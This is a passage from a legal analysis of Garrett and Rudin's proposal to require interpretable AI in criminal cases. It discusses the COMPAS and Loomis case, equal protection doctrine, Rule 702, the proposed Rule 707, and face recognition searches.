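Garrett and Rudin would require a glass box even at sentencing, where the usual rules of evidence do not apply and, they concede, due process protections are weaker. In Loomis, this would probably have meant excluding the score unless the company released the weights. The company's reply indicated that COMPAS is a logistic regression with a small set of factors, which is simple enough for a lawyer to follow.

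In *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) propose a milder remedy. They would let defendants examine the formula under a protective order, and would require that a copy of the software and data behind each score be saved.

A court could reach either result without accepting Garrett's whole theory. Gardner already protects a defendant's chance to "deny or explain" the information behind a sentence. Rodríguez's experience suggests that a person may not have that chance if he can see only the answers.

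Disclosure would probably not have shortened Loomis's sentence, because a readable score would probably have been high too. Besides the twelve arrests, his form listed four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

### The equal protection argument

Garrett and Rudin also argue that black boxes threaten the right to equal protection. They start from Washington v. Davis (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits that Black applicants failed more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that unequal results alone do not violate the Equal Protection Clause. A claimant must prove that the government acted with a discriminatory purpose.

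Garrett and Rudin say a black box hides evidence of discriminatory purpose, because a defendant cannot see whether the system relied on race. The government might claim a compelling interest in using the black box. Garrett and Rudin answer that it has no such interest if a readable tool predicts equally well.

But the government needs a compelling interest only under strict scrutiny, which courts normally apply after a challenger shows that the government classified people by race or acted with a racial purpose. A poor excuse for secrecy doesn't prove either one. Without that proof, a court usually asks only whether the government had a rational reason for its choice, and buying a ready-made commercial tool would probably pass that test. Garrett and Rudin partly acknowledge this by writing "if strict scrutiny did apply". They end with a more modest request, that judges inquire carefully into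 why the government uses a black box.

They also write that the Loomis court relied on a compelling-interest rationale. But the sentence they cite is about judges' need for sound information at sentencing and the usefulness of risk tools, not the need for secrecy. The court was not applying strict scrutiny, because Loomis had not raised an equal protection claim, as the court expressly noted. Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, presented the use of COMPAS as a due process violation.

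Loomis might have had a stronger equal protection claim about gender. Both sides accepted that COMPAS used gender in some way, so he would not have needed to uncover a hidden purpose. Courts require more than a rational basis when the government treats men and women differently. In Craig v. Boren (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite the state's statistics about young men. The secrecy of COMPAS would have hurt Wisconsin, which would have had to justify a calculation it could not fully describe.

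The same claim could also be a problem for some glass boxes. Garrett and Rudin use a one-sentence rule as an example of a readable model. It predicts rearrest for every man aged 18 to 20, but not for a woman of that age with three or fewer prior crimes.

### Is COMPAS racially biased?

The claim that COMPAS is biased against Black defendants comes mainly from ProPublica, a news organization that analyzed scores from Broward County in 2016. It reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as higher risk than white defendants, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased.

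Part of the disagreement is about what counts as fair. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of people labeled high risk and 30 percent of people labeled low risk are rearrested. The score means the same thing for both groups, but if a larger share of one group is labeled high risk, the groups' error rates will differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Labeled high risk | 60 | 30 |
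| High risk, not rearrested | 24 | 12 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 28 | 49 |
| **Share of those not rearrested who had a high-risk label** | **46%** | **20%** |

The two sides can disagree about whether this score is fair because a label means the same for everyone, but harmless people in Group A are more than twice as likely to receive the worse label.

ProPublica had also argued that race was linked to higher scores among people of similar age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues found in 2018 that this analysis wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. When they estimated the effect of age and removed it, knowing a person's race barely helped to predict what remained. They concluded that COMPAS had "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. A formula using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

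They could not confirm their reconstruction without the real formula, so the company's secrecy has also kept it from convincingly clearing its product. In a comment excerpted in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, Garrett cautioned that findings about one tool in one county may not apply to other tools or counties.

Even if ProPublica was right, it showed only unequal results, which are not enough for an equal protection claim under Davis. It measured those results without the formula, by comparing COMPAS scores with later arrests, so a glass box is more useful for finding the cause of a disparity than for detecting one.

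### McCleskey, Armstrong and the turn to policy

Two later Supreme Court cases make a claim about race even harder to win. In McCleskey v. Kemp (1987), a study showed that Georgia defendants were much more likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was white. The Court held that these statistics did not prove discrimination in McCleskey's own case. In United States v. Armstrong (1996), Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges wanted government records to support a claim of selective prosecution. The Court said they first needed some evidence that prosecutors had declined to prosecute similar people of other races.

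A defendant's statistics about COMPAS might not be enough to win, and a court might also find them too weak to justify an order to disclose the formula.

Garrett and Rudin respond that choosing a black box raises different issues from human discretion. The distinction is reasonable, since an expert can inspect a formula but not a juror's mind. A court could build on it by borrowing from Batson v. Kentucky (1986), which requires prosecutors to give a race-neutral reason for removing a juror once the defense has shown signs of discrimination. A state that could not explain how its score worked would struggle to give such a reason. But judges would have to extend a rule made for jury selection, and Garrett and Rudin concede that courts may not yet be receptive to equal protection claims about AI.

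They therefore turn to policy, arguing that legislatures can require tests for discriminatory effects whatever the courts decide. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, gives judges a larger role. She starts from the principle that courts should step in when the political process fails to protect minorities, and argues that AI decision-making poses a similar challenge. If she is right, legislatures may not reliably require such tests.

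Another objection is that making an algorithm transparent does not address the causes of racial inequality. Villasenor and Foggo quote Sandra Mayson, a law professor, who argues that any prediction carries past inequality into the future. If police make more arrests in Black neighborhoods, people there will have longer records. Any formula that counts arrests will then tend to give them higher scores, whether or not anyone can understand how it works.

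Rudin and colleagues answered a similar objection in 2020 by arguing that judges who decide without data are black boxes too, and are more biased and less consistent than a formula, which its designers can adjust for everyone at once. This is a good reason not to replace risk scores with judges' guesses. But Mayson's objection applies to those guesses as well, and a judge can punish someone for a crime without predicting whether they will commit another.

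Raising or lowering scores according to race may also create a legal problem, because it would be an explicit racial classification and trigger strict scrutiny. Lawmakers who can read the formula have a safer option. They could remove a factor, such as minor arrests, for everyone and measure how that changes accuracy and the racial gap.

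## Garrett's proposed rules for judges and legislatures

Garrett and Rudin doubt that constitutional rights alone will protect defendants, because many cannot afford to fight for disclosure and face pressure to plead guilty. They therefore propose a rule that judges could apply now and legislatures could enact. Any AI used in a criminal case would have to be interpretable unless the government showed "something like a compelling state interest" in using a black box.

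The main effect of the proposed rule would be to make the prosecutor explain why the defense cannot examine how an algorithm works. Judges have often presumed in favor of black boxes to protect companies' interests, which leaves the defendant to explain why he needs that access. The rule would cover investigations, bail and sentencing as well as trials.

### When the government could use a black box

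Garrett and Rudin can imagine the government keeping parts of a model from the public for national security reasons. Independent researchers would still have to vet the model under security safeguards, and defense lawyers would still need a glass box. The exception is narrow because national security can justify hiding a model but not building one that nobody can follow. Federal judges already handle classified evidence under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, and a defense lawyer with a security clearance could read a classified score sheet.

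The government could also use a black box that performed much better than any interpretable model. Garrett and Rudin accept that such systems may appear soon, though they think black boxes have no such advantage now. The government would have to give detailed evidence of the system's performance and show why an interpretable model could not do the job.

They do not say how large the advantage must be. Suppose a black box finds the right person in 90 of 100 test searches and a readable system finds him in 86. A police chief might call that difference compelling, but a defense lawyer would ask how many innocent people each system listed, and a judge would need both figures.

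It is also unclear what happens if nobody has built a readable system for comparison. The government could argue that the lack of one proves its case, or a judge could hold that the government has not met its burden. Garrett and Rudin seem to favor the stricter answer, since they call it "an appropriate response" for cities to stop using face recognition when no glass box is available. For now, their presumption would come close to a ban on police face searches.

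Once the government had met its burden, it could use the black box with "explainable rather than fully interpretable outputs". This condition is odd, because the same article calls after-the-fact explanations misleading and inappropriate in criminal justice. An error rate from realistic tests would be more useful to a defendant than an explanation that may be wrong.

### What Rule 702 already requires

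Part of the proposal relies on existing evidence law, mainly Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts and has counterparts in most states. Many judges had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury, so an amendment that took effect in December 2023 clarified that judges must decide them. The party offering an expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, has a sufficient factual basis, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

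In his slides *AI, Rule 702, and Criminal Justice* (2024), Garrett highlights the drafters' comment that the amendment to Rule 702 is "especially pertinent" to forensic experts. The drafters also wanted judges to receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible.

Garrett and Rudin argue that a party cannot readily show that a method is reliable if nobody can interpret how the AI worked. That goes too far, because good testing can show that a method is reliable even when its workings are obscure. Their argument is stronger for the requirement about the particular case, because a system that works on average may have failed in that case.

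Suppose a company tests its face recognition system on 1,000 photographs. It makes 19 mistakes on 950 clear pictures and 20 mistakes on 50 pictures taken at night from above. The company can truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy. But if the photograph in court came from a ceiling camera at night, the relevant accuracy is 60 percent.

Separate tests on dark photographs would fix much of this problem without making the system readable. A readable system might also reveal that it had matched two men because they wore the same glasses, which those tests would not show. A judge applying Rule 702 properly would want the right error rate in every case, and would have the most reason to want a readable result when the image was unusual.

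Rule 702 has two large gaps, since it does not apply at sentencing, where judges used COMPAS, or to a search that only gives police a name. A Maryland appeals court held in Geiger v. State (2017) that reliability "does not matter" for such a search, because the computer's identification never becomes evidence. Garrett and Rudin fear that even at trial, judges will be as lenient with AI as some have been with older forensic methods.

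Evidence rules also apply to both the government and the defense, while the proposed presumption would put a burden only on the government. In Washington v. Puloka (2024), for example, a trial judge excluded an AI-enhanced video offered by the defense, partly because admitting it would lead to a dispute about the "non-peer-reviewable-process used by the AI model".

### Proposed Rule 707

A party might avoid Rule 702 by not calling an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

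The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. The draft applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought the rule was premature. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed that it was premature, saying that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.

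Others worried that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, the law professor who wrote about machine testimony, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that lawyers can already offer AI evidence without an expert, but a rule describing how to do so could still make them more willing to try.

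The Justice Department and others had also raised concerns about requiring advance notice, so the published draft mentioned notice only in the committee's commentary. The rule itself would not have given defendants a right to learn before trial that prosecutors planned to use AI evidence.

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee rewrote the draft to address several of these objections. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and requires reasonable notice, according to the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

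The committee's commentary starts from a position similar to Garrett and Rudin's. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not proved the system reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low, so a thoroughly tested neural network could qualify. Under Garrett and Rudin's rule, the government would also have to show why a readable model could not perform the same task.

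The committee put off seeking public comment on the new version and planned to have technology experts and lawyers examine it that fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

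Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, it would not cover most facial recognition searches, because prosecutors seldom offer the match as evidence at trial. The title of Bellin's paper proposes hearsay law as the solution instead. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably did not apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

### What legislatures would require

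Garrett and Rudin want statutes to require interpretable AI for most police investigations and to require agencies to validate every system on adequate data. The requirement would apply whenever a system's output could help investigate and potentially convict someone.

This requirement is very broad. Detectives can use neural networks to transcribe recorded phone calls, for instance, and a defense lawyer can check the transcript by listening to the recording. Knowing how the network worked would add little. A legislature could sensibly exempt tools whose results people can check directly and keep the requirement for risk scores, which nobody can check by examining the defendant.

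In his slides, Garrett adds that someone independent of the developer should test every system on realistic materials. There are good reasons for this whether or not the system is readable. For more than fifteen years, the FBI used DNA statistics that contained simple mathematical errors, which outsiders could not detect because the FBI had not published the figures. Researchers have also found that DNA programs designed for the same job produce different results.

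Garrett has made similar proposals to the federal government. When the White House asked for ideas about an "AI Bill of Rights", he and Rudin wrote in *Letter to White House* that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency in criminal cases. This is a stronger claim than the one in their article, which allows that a black box might perform better. In the letter, they also urged the government to enforce existing constitutional rights before relying on new ones.

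In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, a later memo to the National Institute of Justice, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues emphasized testing more. They argued that AI in criminal justice must be interpretable and that its models and data must undergo adequate, transparent and independent tests. The institute, the Justice Department's research agency, had asked for advice because of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

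Existing laws and bills include parts of this program, but none contains all of it.

| Measure | Testing | Information and access | Must the system be readable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State's face recognition law | Agencies must report on the system and its data | Agencies must tell defendants before trial that they used it | No | In force since July 2021 |
| Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act | Federal standards agency would vet algorithms | Companies could not use trade secrets to block access | No | Bills of 2021 and 2024 lapsed |
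| EU AI Act | Developers must assess high-risk systems before use | Agencies must receive clear documentation | Partly: users must be able to interpret the output | Law since August 2024, with duties phased in |
| Garrett and Rudin's proposal | Independent validation | Defendants could see how the system reached its result | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Not enacted |

Garrett and Rudin consider Washington's law a good model for testing, but under it a defendant could learn that police had used face recognition and still not learn why the software matched him. The forensic algorithms bill would have removed the trade secret problem that arose in the DNA cases, but it would not have made neural networks interpretable.

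The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring interpretability. Garrett and Rudin read a draft that said "users" should be able to interpret a system's output, and they hoped regulators would take this to mean that users must be able to see which factors the system used in each case. But "users" here means the agencies operating the system, not the people they accuse. The final Act separately gives some affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but that may not give them a model they can read. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until December 2027.

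Garrett and Rudin cite as a warning the First Step Act of 2018, which ordered a new risk assessment for federal prisoners. The law required annual validation and trained staff, but it did not require a glass box or define high, medium or low risk. The developers of the tool, called PATTERN, later disclosed design errors. Garrett and Rudin say a glass box approach could have avoided these mishaps. That is doubtful, because PATTERN is already a readable points table that the Justice Department has published.

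### Trade secrets and public money

Companies object that they will not invest in software if courts make them reveal how it works. Garrett and Rudin cite the usual reply that a company can disclose its methods under seal and that no established privilege protects those methods. The claim about privilege is too simple, because California's evidence code recognizes a trade secret privilege unless it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. In 2015 a California appeals court relied on that privilege to keep TrueAllele's source code from a murder defendant.

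Disclosure under a protective order, as in the Pickett case, works well for source code but less well for a glass box. If the whole product is a one-page score sheet and hundreds of defendants receive it, the company will struggle to keep it secret.

Garrett and Rudin accept that companies may find open, interpretable products less profitable. But they argue that the government should not reward secrecy without substantial proof that the secret product performs better, and should not pay for a black box that could have been interpretable. They point out that researchers have already built simple tools to predict domestic violence and reduce unnecessary police stops, and free software to interpret DNA mixtures.

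This argument is persuasive for risk scores. A state could pay researchers once to build and test a score sheet, then publish it, instead of paying a company for each use. Building a face recognition system takes far more data and specialist work, so companies' investment matters more for those systems. Police departments could still make independent testing and full records a condition of purchase, and they would not need to wait for a court to recognize a new right.

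### Should the safeguards depend on the risk?

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, argues for safeguards that vary with the risk rather than a single presumption. He also argues that due process calls for evaluating how well a system works. In a 2020 paper on testing face recognition, Ho and colleagues warned that accuracy on a standard test may not carry over to an agency's own images, and that results also depend on how people respond to the system's output.

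Garrett and Rudin partly agree. They say the government's burden may be different at an airport, and note that Washington lets agencies use face recognition to find missing people. But in criminal cases, they would apply the same strong presumption to a lead as to trial evidence, because a lead can quickly become serious, as it did for Francisco Arteaga.

Ho's emphasis on evaluation still seems better suited to current face recognition, because judges can order tests of existing systems and nobody has yet built a readable one that they could require instead. The presumption makes more sense for risk scores, where readable alternatives exist and seem to predict about as well. Garrett and Rudin's forthcoming article on reliability testing may bring the two approaches closer.

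### One face search under the presumption

Suppose a camera films a shop robbery at night, and police want to compare the robber's face with two million mugshots. The only system they have for this is a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret.

Before running the search, the police department would have to justify the system with independent tests on similar dark images and evidence that no readable system could do the job. Detectives could run the search only if the department had both, and would otherwise have to investigate in other ways. They should save the original image, any edits, the software version and the full list of candidates. They should also look for other evidence before showing a witness the suspect's photograph, because the system picks lookalikes, and an honest witness can also mistake a lookalike for the culprit.

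A hypothetical example shows why tests on similar images are needed. Suppose the system wrongly matches one mugshot in a million, the robber's photograph is in the database half the time, and the system finds it in 90 percent of those cases. A hundred searches would produce about 200 wrong names and 45 right ones, so about 18 percent of the names would be right. If dark images made false matches ten times as common, there would be about 2,000 wrong names, and only 2 percent of the names would be right.

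The prosecutor would have to tell the defense about the search and hand over the records, including any held by another police force. She would have to defend the department's choice of system in court. Saying that the match was only a lead, or quoting the company's overall accuracy, would not be enough. To have an expert present the match to the jury, she would also have to satisfy Rule 702.

The judge would first decide whether the government had overcome the presumption. The government might succeed if it had tests on dark images and had seriously tried but failed to find a readable system. The defense could still use the error rate and the other candidates to challenge the identification. A readable system could also help the defense by showing, for example, that the match depended on a part of the face that a detective had edited.

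If the government failed, excluding the match would achieve little, because the jury would probably never have heard about it anyway. To make the rule effective, the judge might also have to exclude the witness's identification, but Garrett and Rudin do not say when a judge should do so.
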